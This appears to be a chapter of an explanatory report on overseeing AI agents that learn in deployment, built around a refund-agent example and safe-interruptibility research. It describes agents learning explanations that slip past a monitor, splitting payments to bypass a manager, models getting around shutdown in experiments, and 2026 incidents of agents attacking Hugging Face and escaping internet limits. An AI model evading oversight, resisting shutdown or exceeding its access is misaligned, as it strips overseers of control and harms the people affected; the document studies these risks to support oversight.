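| Original monitor and permissions | 10,009 | 9 | 42 |
| False-alarm rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | 1,009 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Narrower permissions | 509 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Both changes | 59 | 9 | 0.25 |

Narrower permissions would probably also prevent some of the harmful actions. For example, a refund agent that cannot look up home addresses cannot disclose them, no matter how bad its notes become.

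The company could reduce false alarms by raising the level of suspicion that triggers an alert, but the monitor might then miss more harmful actions. If it caught only 60% of them, four a day would get past it instead of one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested monitors on 125 actions by coding agents, most chosen to be hard to judge. Catching every dangerous action meant flagging nearly all the safe ones too. It is also not always clear which alerts are false. When Turan had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer, the cautious one rated 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe.

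A company could also add a second monitor that checks only the first one's alerts. If it kept 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, staff would review about 108 alerts a day, and the two monitors together would catch 81% of the harmful actions. This calculation assumes that the second monitor is as accurate on cases the first got wrong as on any others, which is optimistic if both run on similar models.

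Under the original arrangement, each of the 42 reviewers sees about 240 alerts a day, and roughly one a week is a real case. The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise real cases when they see them.

### How well people review

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions.

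| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

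Better information clearly helped. Spelling out the effect may have helped further, but the results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 more. Where the harm depended on several linked steps, volunteers made the same number of mistakes with both of the fuller screens, 7 out of 30. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. The test was also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because half the requests were harmful instead of one in 1,100.

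Poor approval prompts also cause problems in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt showed the user a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any code. In a larger number of reports, users had switched the prompts off.

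People also approve overreaching actions that they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject every action let through 40% of the overreaching ones.

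In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and passed on the doubtful ones. It referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so all the failures were human. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions overall, compared with 60% for approval one by one, yet people in all three groups felt similarly in control.

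Going beyond the task isn't always harmful. The action people approved most was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61%. The third group's result is less reliable because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment.

Expertise helps people catch agents' mistakes, but experts still miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills use a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed these checks. Those who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

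Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had found the fault. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. Time was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Managers can therefore judge how thorough reviews are better by how long they take than by how confident the reviewers feel.

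A visible failure made people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are very small, but if the pattern is real, a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless alerts between two real ones will rarely be at their most attentive when a real one appears.

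Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's readings of greenhouse-gas figures in company reports. Some of the readings were deliberately wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an error if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A shop can reduce the effect of extra effort by making a refund as easy to refuse as to approve, because tired staff will tend to approve if that takes one click and a refusal needs a written explanation.

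People with a stake in the result may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the others used paid online workers with little reason to care about the result. Several studies cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that human involvement can also improve an agent's results. Even with the least informative screen, the volunteers in the approval experiment refused 45% of harmful requests, so the experiments are a poor reason to remove the person, even though they show that a person can't be counted on to catch everything.

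### How oversight wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When a machine does the routine work, people get less practice and lose track of what is going on, yet they are expected to take over in the rare cases the machine cannot handle. An agent makes this harder because it takes many steps quickly and keeps asking for permission, so its user has to follow a plan they did not make.

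Approval fatigue sets in within hours, as people who have approved a long run of harmless requests stop reading them. Skills decline more slowly, over months. Staff who no longer decide refund cases themselves may get worse at spotting false claims, and new staff may never learn to spot them.

Turan simulated the effect of fatigue. In the simulation, a reviewer judges perfectly up to a capacity of $C$ alerts and then tires, so that reliability at alert number $\ell$ is

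$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0, \ell - C)\big).$$

When the simulated reviewer had a capacity of 50, referring fewer actions to it made the system safer, even though the monitor then missed some dangerous ones. The system let 39% of dangerous actions through when the monitor referred everything, but 22% when it referred 72% of actions.

By the same formula, each of the 42 reviewers, with a capacity of 50, would be down to 20% reliability by the 90th alert, three hours into the day. Over 240 alerts their reliability would average about 43%, so they would recognise about four of the nine real cases. Turan chose the shape of this curve and did not measure it in people, and breaks would presumably help. But 42 reviewers are enough only if they stay attentive all day, and a larger team with fewer alerts each might catch more.

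An attacker could also tire reviewers by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects such attacks and that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a central weakness. Microsoft argues for referring only uncertain or high-impact actions to people, which fits the simulation.

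The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on older research into automation, early studies of chatbots and accounts by users. Passi also worked on the laboratory study and the interviews with developers, so the three sources are not independent. According to Scientific American, a study of Polish doctors who perform endoscopies shows how quickly AI tools can erode ability. Nobody seems to have followed people who oversee AI agents for long enough to measure such a loss.

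Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan that is already under way. They accept in part the objection that better screens will solve the problem, and the approval experiment supports this, but a clear screen does not relieve a reviewer's fatigue. Feedback may also help. In the programming study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase.

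Mitchell and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's, do some cases without the agent, or rotate between tasks. People who benefit from an approval should not be the ones who give it. Managers could also test reviewers by planting known errors among the alerts. Five planted errors a day would add only 2% to a reviewer's 240 daily alerts, and after 20 working days the manager could estimate the share of errors the reviewer misses to within about 9 percentage points.

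Planted errors are especially useful because failing oversight can look the same as good oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may be overloaded long before any failure reveals it. But planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may learn to recognise the planted cases.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text as well as the log. Suppose the refund agent decides to pay $80 for a parcel that may have been lost. The payment would look ordinary, but the reasoning might include "this customer has complained twice, and a refund will end the conversation". A monitor could then catch a bad habit before the payment goes out, even if this customer deserved the money.

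An agent's written reasoning isn't always a true account of why it acted. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's reasoning did not reflect what had determined its actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. Passi and Singh are particularly sceptical of explanations that an agent gives after acting. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence, because the model may have used it to reach the decision, but a monitor should still compare it with what the agent did.

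Honest reasoning can also be wrong. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents whose duties conflict, cites an AISI incident report in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. They explained away evidence that they were acting on the real internet and affecting real people. A monitor that looked only for harmful intentions might have let this reasoning pass, so monitors also have to look for dangerous mistakes.

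Learning can make an agent's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. If a supplier rewards short answers, the model may also write down less of its reasoning. An agent with a memory store may not need to repeat an argument it has already reduced to a rule in its notes, so the monitor has to read the notes too. Monitoring is hardest when the agent learns from the monitor itself.

### When an agent learns from its monitor

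Suppose the refund agent sometimes tries to pay a claim that it should refuse. The monitor blocks 90% of these payments when the agent justifies them with the plain facts, but only 40% when it calls them "goodwill". At first the agent uses the goodwill explanation 10% of the time, so the monitor blocks 85% of the bad payments overall.

The agent keeps a note of each explanation that worked, and in the next round it uses each one in proportion to its past successes. The goodwill explanation gets through 60% of the time and the plain one 10%, so the ratio of goodwill to plain explanations grows sixfold in each round:

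$$\frac{g_{n+1}}{1-g_{n+1}} = \frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{g_n}{1-g_n},$$

where $g_n$ is the share of goodwill explanations in round $n$. This share rises from 10% to 40%, then to 80% and 96%. The share of bad payments that the monitor blocks falls from 85% to 70%, 50% and 42%. Nobody has changed the monitor, and the agent has no plan to deceive it. It has only repeated what worked.

Training on human approvals can also weaken oversight. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired reviewers approve plans that sound fluent, the developer treats these approvals as signs of success, and training makes the agent produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, without an experiment to show how fast it would happen. The loop resembles the simple model by Clymer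 and colleagues in which an AI trains against a detector until the detector stops working.

Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of whatever the agent learns from would help, but it is difficult because an agent can usually tell that a payment did not go through. A supplier can at least leave blocked payments out of its training data, and a shop can stop the agent from writing notes about them. The shop could also run a second monitor on a sample of past cases and keep its verdicts from the agent. If the first monitor's alerts become rarer while the second finds as many bad payments as before, the agent is probably learning to get past the first.

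### How late people noticed in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long even a leading laboratory can take to notice what its agents have done. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

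METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. One person spending two minutes on each item would need some 290 working days to read them all. The agents were taking a test, not learning in deployment, but they could pass on discoveries through their messages much as agents do through a shared memory store.

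OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer, and the company disclosed this in late September (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). The disclosure date does not show when staff first noticed. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The model's weights were being adjusted at the time, but through training before release rather than through work for customers.

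In response, OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards.

Learning in deployment would make delays like these more serious, though none of these incidents shows that learning caused the delay. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began. An agent updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can be, would go through about 43 versions in that time. Staff would then have to work out which version had acted and whether later versions had learned to do the same.

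## Stopping and correcting an agent that learns from being stopped

Once staff notice that an agent is doing harm, they have to stop it. Stopping a frozen agent does not change how it behaves when they restart it, but an agent that learns may learn from the interruption to avoid situations in which people interrupt it.

Suppose a manager steps in whenever the refund agent proposes a payment above its $100 limit. These cases take longer, and customers complain about the wait. The agent might then write a note that two payments of $75 go through faster than one of $150. The note looks like an efficiency tip, but following it would bypass the manager.

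### A robot that learns to stay inside

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside.

In a simplified version, each sorting job earns 0.6, and each outdoor job earns 1 if the robot finishes it and 0 if the person steps in. If the person steps in half the time, outdoor jobs earn 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from its total reward will come to prefer sorting. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 1 for outdoor jobs and moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Five interruptions in a row would lower it to $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, just below the value of sorting. The person stepped in only to keep the robot out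 of the rain, and the warehouse still needs the outdoor jobs done.

Interruptions that affect both jobs equally would not cause this problem. If the person also stopped half of the sorting jobs, the averages would be 0.5 for the outdoor job and 0.3 for sorting, and the robot would keep going outside.

Some obvious remedies don't work well. One is to switch off learning when someone presses the stop button, but *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the robot still collects less reward in a trial if the button ends it. Another is to delete interrupted jobs from the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this can introduce a different bias. Suppose staff block the 40 worst of 100 furniture refunds that the agent proposes, and the supplier deletes those cases. The other 60 all went well, so the agent learns that refunding furniture is always right. Cursor had a similar problem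 when it discarded training examples with invalid tool calls.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as standing still, and its records look as if it had chosen those actions itself. If $\pi$ is its normal policy, the interruptible version is

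$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $I(h)$ determines whether to interrupt the agent after that history, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the substitute policy. The number $\theta_t$ limits how often an interruption takes effect and rises towards 1 over time.

The normal policy is safely interruptible if, despite learning from interrupted experience, it ends up doing as well as the best possible policy would if nobody ever interrupted it again:

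$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\right] = 0.$$

$V$ is the expected future reward without interruptions, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $h_t$ is the history that the interrupted agent produced. The condition must hold for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, with some suitable $\theta_t$. A weaker version requires the gap to vanish only on average over time. The robot that stays inside fails the condition because it would still be sorting boxes after the rain had stopped permanently.

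Whether an agent passes depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the future reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After an action earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, each method moves the old value towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

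The factor $\gamma$, which gives later rewards less weight, can be ignored here. Suppose that, once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because its target uses the best available action even when the operator makes the robot stand still. Sarsa's target uses the action the robot actually took next. Half the time that was standing still, so Sarsa gives going outside a value of 0.5 and the robot chooses sorting. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by using an action drawn from the robot's normal policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

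An agent that doesn't learn to avoid being interrupted may also fail to learn to avoid things it should. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained agents in a small grid world where a supervisor could stop them unless they first disabled an off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or a modified Sarsa left the switch alone. Agents trained with standard Sarsa disabled it, as did those trained with evolution strategies, a method that searches directly for whatever policy earns the most reward. In another grid world, agents could drink whisky, which made many of their later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning or the modified Sarsa drank it, while those trained with the other two methods avoided it.

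In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour and stopped it in the real task if it exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. Evolution strategies produced agents that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agents tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor stopped them. They received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

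### Assumptions that modern agents break

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A refund agent rarely sees the same conversation twice, and it can't undo disclosing a customer's address. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run that agent.

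The guarantee applies only in the limit, so it sets no bound on how long a bias can last. It also requires the stop button to fail sometimes, because an agent that people always stop in a certain situation never learns what would have happened next. One schedule that satisfies the proof is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ no greater than 1. With $c = 1$, about 7% of button presses would still have no effect after a million steps, a failure rate that few shops would accept for payments. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but slows the exploration that the proof requires.

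Language-model agents usually learn through policy gradients, the method behind Cursor's updates, rather than through a table of values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies both policy gradients and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this. It also warns that its simplified measure of safe interruptibility can fail if an agent knows in advance whether someone will interrupt it. A refund agent could easily learn this from a note saying that the manager reviews furniture claims on Mondays.

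A shop also doesn't want its agent to ignore every interruption. Rain isn't evidence about whether fetching boxes is a good idea, but a blocked refund may well mean that the refund was wrong. Robotics researchers already use such corrections for training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method, RLIF, that gives the agent a negative reward when a person takes over. An agent trained this way could learn to avoid the mistake, or to make it only where a person wouldn't notice.

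### The off-switch game

An agent could also accept an off switch because it has something to gain from human judgment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A rational person who knows $U$ will allow the action if $U$ is positive and otherwise switch the robot off. The gain from deferring is

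$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

Suppose a refund is worth +10 if the claim is genuine and −6 if it is false, and both are equally likely. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 6 = 2$. Deferring to a person who blocks the false claims raises this by 3, to $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$.

With a perfectly rational person, the gain is never negative, but it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. When the probability $p$ that the claim is genuine is at least 37.5%, the gain is $6(1-p)$. The last column of the table is for a reviewer who makes mistakes as often as the volunteers who had the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment. Those volunteers approved 85.8% of legitimate requests and 24.2% of harmful ones.

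| Chance that the claim is genuine | Value of acting at once | Gain from deferring to a perfect reviewer | Gain from deferring to a fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| 75% | 6.00 | 1.50 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 8.40 | 0.60 | −0.82 |
| 99% | 9.84 | 0.06 | −1.36 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 | −1.42 |

With the fallible reviewer, the agent does better by acting alone once it is more than about 76% sure. As an extreme example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

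Learning tends to make an agent more certain. Suppose the refund agent starts at even odds that a claim is genuine, then finds four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is genuine as if it is not. It is then 94% sure, and the gain from deferring to a perfect reviewer has dropped from 3 to 0.35. This does little harm if the agent's confidence is justified. But if it has learned from star ratings that almost every refund is right, it will expect little gain from deferring, even in the cases where a manager would disagree.

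Developers can't solve this by keeping an agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

### Objections and replies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. If it has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. An agent that learns in deployment has many such sources, including customers' reactions and its own notes.

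Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the result also depends on how the agent reasons. An agent that gives special weight to the worst outcome may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly may also have reason to refuse free information. Even an agent without these problems may misunderstand its user's answer. In one example, an assistant can book a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If the assistant had more than about a 1.2% chance of mishearing yes as no or no as yes, booking at once would be better.

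One reply is to design the reward so that it favours asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, and the agent can act or ask at each one. The agent accepts oversight because of the rewards it has learned, not because of built-in uncertainty about what people want. This could work for an agent that has become confident, if its rewards after release still favour asking. Star ratings probably wouldn't favour it, because customers dislike waiting.

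Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some apparently mild conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent can take a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and if it cares about people's wishes, it has a further reason to comply. This is a good reply for an agent that still gives weight to such requests, but a weaker one if the agent has learned that most interruptions are mistakes.

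Another proposal is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they gain nothing by delaying shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in grid worlds, and Thorstad examines a drawback of the method. In his example, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, which gives the agent time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while an agent trained to have no preference chooses at random between the short game and the long one. It therefore misses coins, and the loss could be very large if the long game offered many more of them.

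### A person who blocks and a program that imitates

Staff can also block dangerous actions while an agent learns, instead of relying on it to accept correction. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A program called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over, with the game running at full speed.

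The researchers defined the catastrophes. In Pong, the agent caused one by moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, by shooting its own defensive barriers. The agents learned to play both games well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop.

An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in Road Runner because the agent found a way around it. A player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level, where this agent earned more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, in a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in those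 examples and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

Agents that received large penalties still caused catastrophes at a low rate once nobody was blocking them. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted to cause one. It did so about 12 times per 1,000 games while it was learning and 3 times with learning switched off. Switching off learning and also removing the randomness from its choices brought this to zero, but removing only the randomness did not help. They conclude that the agent kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were. For an agent that never stops learning, this is a reason to keep blocking catastrophic actions even after a long record of good behaviour.

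The person's time was the main obstacle to using the method more widely. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have taken 110 days. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, they estimate at least a year. Similarly, if one refund request in 1,000 involves a particular fraud, a shop with 200 requests a day needs about 600 days to collect 120 examples. A supplier with 500 shops could collect them in just over a day.

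### Do language-model agents accept shutdown and correction?

Most of the evidence on shutdown comes from frozen models. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%.

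The models may mostly have been trying to finish their assigned task. A Google DeepMind team found that explaining how to comply with the strengthened request eliminated resistance in the three models it tested. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the 13 models gave little sign of resisting. These results are poor evidence that agents try to preserve themselves, but they show that compliance can depend on how an instruction is worded. An agent that edits its own standing instructions could weaken that wording without intending to. To show that learning agents keep accepting shutdown, researchers would need to repeat such tests after the agents had worked for months and been interrupted many times.

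Correcting an agent in the middle of a task is also difficult. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents whose users interrupted long tasks after the agents had made lasting changes, and even powerful models had trouble handling the interruptions well. After an interruption, an agent has to work out which of its earlier steps still fit the new request and which to reverse.

Obeying every correction isn't safe either, because people can be wrong or dishonest. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) points out that a robot that does so may only replace one error with another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from people with the authority to give it, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. A submissive refund agent would stop checking photos if a customer claiming to be the manager told it to.

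### Stopping an agent in practice

A shop should decide in advance who can stop its agent. The developer, the company that uses the agent, its operator and its users may all be entitled to some say in what it does, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that choosing between them is partly a question of governance. At the refund desk, customers could end their own conversations, any member of staff could pause the agent, and the supplier could pause it in every shop. The shop could let only managers restart it, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a premature restart.

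Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to respond only to stop signals that its designers have specified, such as a digitally signed message. For payments, it is safer still to let the payment system cancel the agent's access, because that stop is outside the agent and works no matter what the agent has learned.

A stop also has to take effect quickly. The retailer's bot that sent over 50 false messages a minute would have sent over 500 more during a ten-minute delay. Limiting the agent's speed gives staff more time to step in. If the payment system allows at most 20 refunds an hour of up to $100 each, the shop can lose no more than $2,000 in refunds for each hour that a fault goes unnoticed.

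An immediate stop can leave work half finished. If staff stop the agent after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. Giving each refund a unique reference number lets the payment system reject the duplicate. Staff also need a list of open cases and the agent's promises to each customer. For planned stops, such as nightly maintenance, Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an agent should prepare its current tasks so that the interruption does little damage, though this may require a different method from theirs. The refund agent could stop taking new cases at 1:30 and finish the open ones by 2:00. In an emergency, staff should stop it immediately, because the unfinished work may be causing the harm.

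Stopping the agent's actions should also stop its learning, so that it can't write a note about the interruption before staff have decided what it should learn. If a refund was wrong, staff can add a correction that explains why. If they stopped the agent for maintenance, it has nothing to learn from the interruption. In the following weeks, staff should look for signs that the agent is avoiding them, such as more payments just below $100 or more customers who receive two refunds for the same order.

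## How much oversight to require

Testing an agent's updates, watching its actions and being ready to stop it all take staff time, and some of this work slows the agent down. Having staff approve every request at the refund desk would take more than one full-time employee, but without any approvals the shop would be relying on whatever the agent had taught itself. Writers on AI agents disagree about how much oversight to require between these extremes. For a learning agent, the answer depends on how well its past record predicts the behavior of its present version.

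### Positions on autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should avoid building agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. It describes five levels of AI system. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it decides how to call a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. Through the fourth level, people still determine which functions exist. At the fifth, the model writes new functions and runs them.

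"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how increasing an agent's autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and security. It finds that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as the help an agent can give, but so do risks to safety, privacy and security. It finds no clear benefit from full autonomy. As a warning, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

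The argument is most convincing about the step to the top level, where an agent writes its own code. Below that level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around the block that they didn't foresee. A learning agent could reach the top level after release, for example by rewriting the part of its scaffold that contains its $100 limit.

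Supporters of full autonomy say it could compensate for human error. They also say that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over general AI. This leaves open how much control is enough for the many agents that are less than fully autonomous.

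*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that teams of people and agents should come before autonomous agents, because language models make things up, misread vague instructions and can't be held legally responsible. A person on the team can correct the facts, explain what the instruction meant and answer for the result. The argument about responsibility is the weakest, because making a reviewer answerable for an error doesn't help her see it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that tests of such teams usually don't measure how much work the teams create for people. They also complain that most teams treat the model as fixed, so it never learns from the people it works with. Their ideal agent would therefore learn from its teammates, although they list drift among the unsolved problems.

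Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design choice. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a simple one can run unattended if its only tool is a calculator. They define five levels of autonomy by what the user still has to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | High-stakes work that needs expertise |
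| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over | Work the agent can't do reliably, or that the user wants to learn |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Long tasks that depend on the user's knowledge or taste |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems and signs off important actions | Large numbers of low-stakes decisions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency stop | Closed environments, or tasks that human involvement makes worse |

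The refund agent works at level 4 because it pays small refunds on its own but needs approval for large ones. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers at this level will stop paying attention, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade them to approve risky actions. They concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, so their view is closer to that of Mitchell and colleagues than their framework suggests. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

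Feng and colleagues would find an agent's level by first letting it try a set of tasks alone, then adding human help step by step until it succeeded often enough. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate it. Renewal would be quicker after a minor change. The refund agent writes about 200 notes a day, so someone would have to decide whether a note counts as a change.

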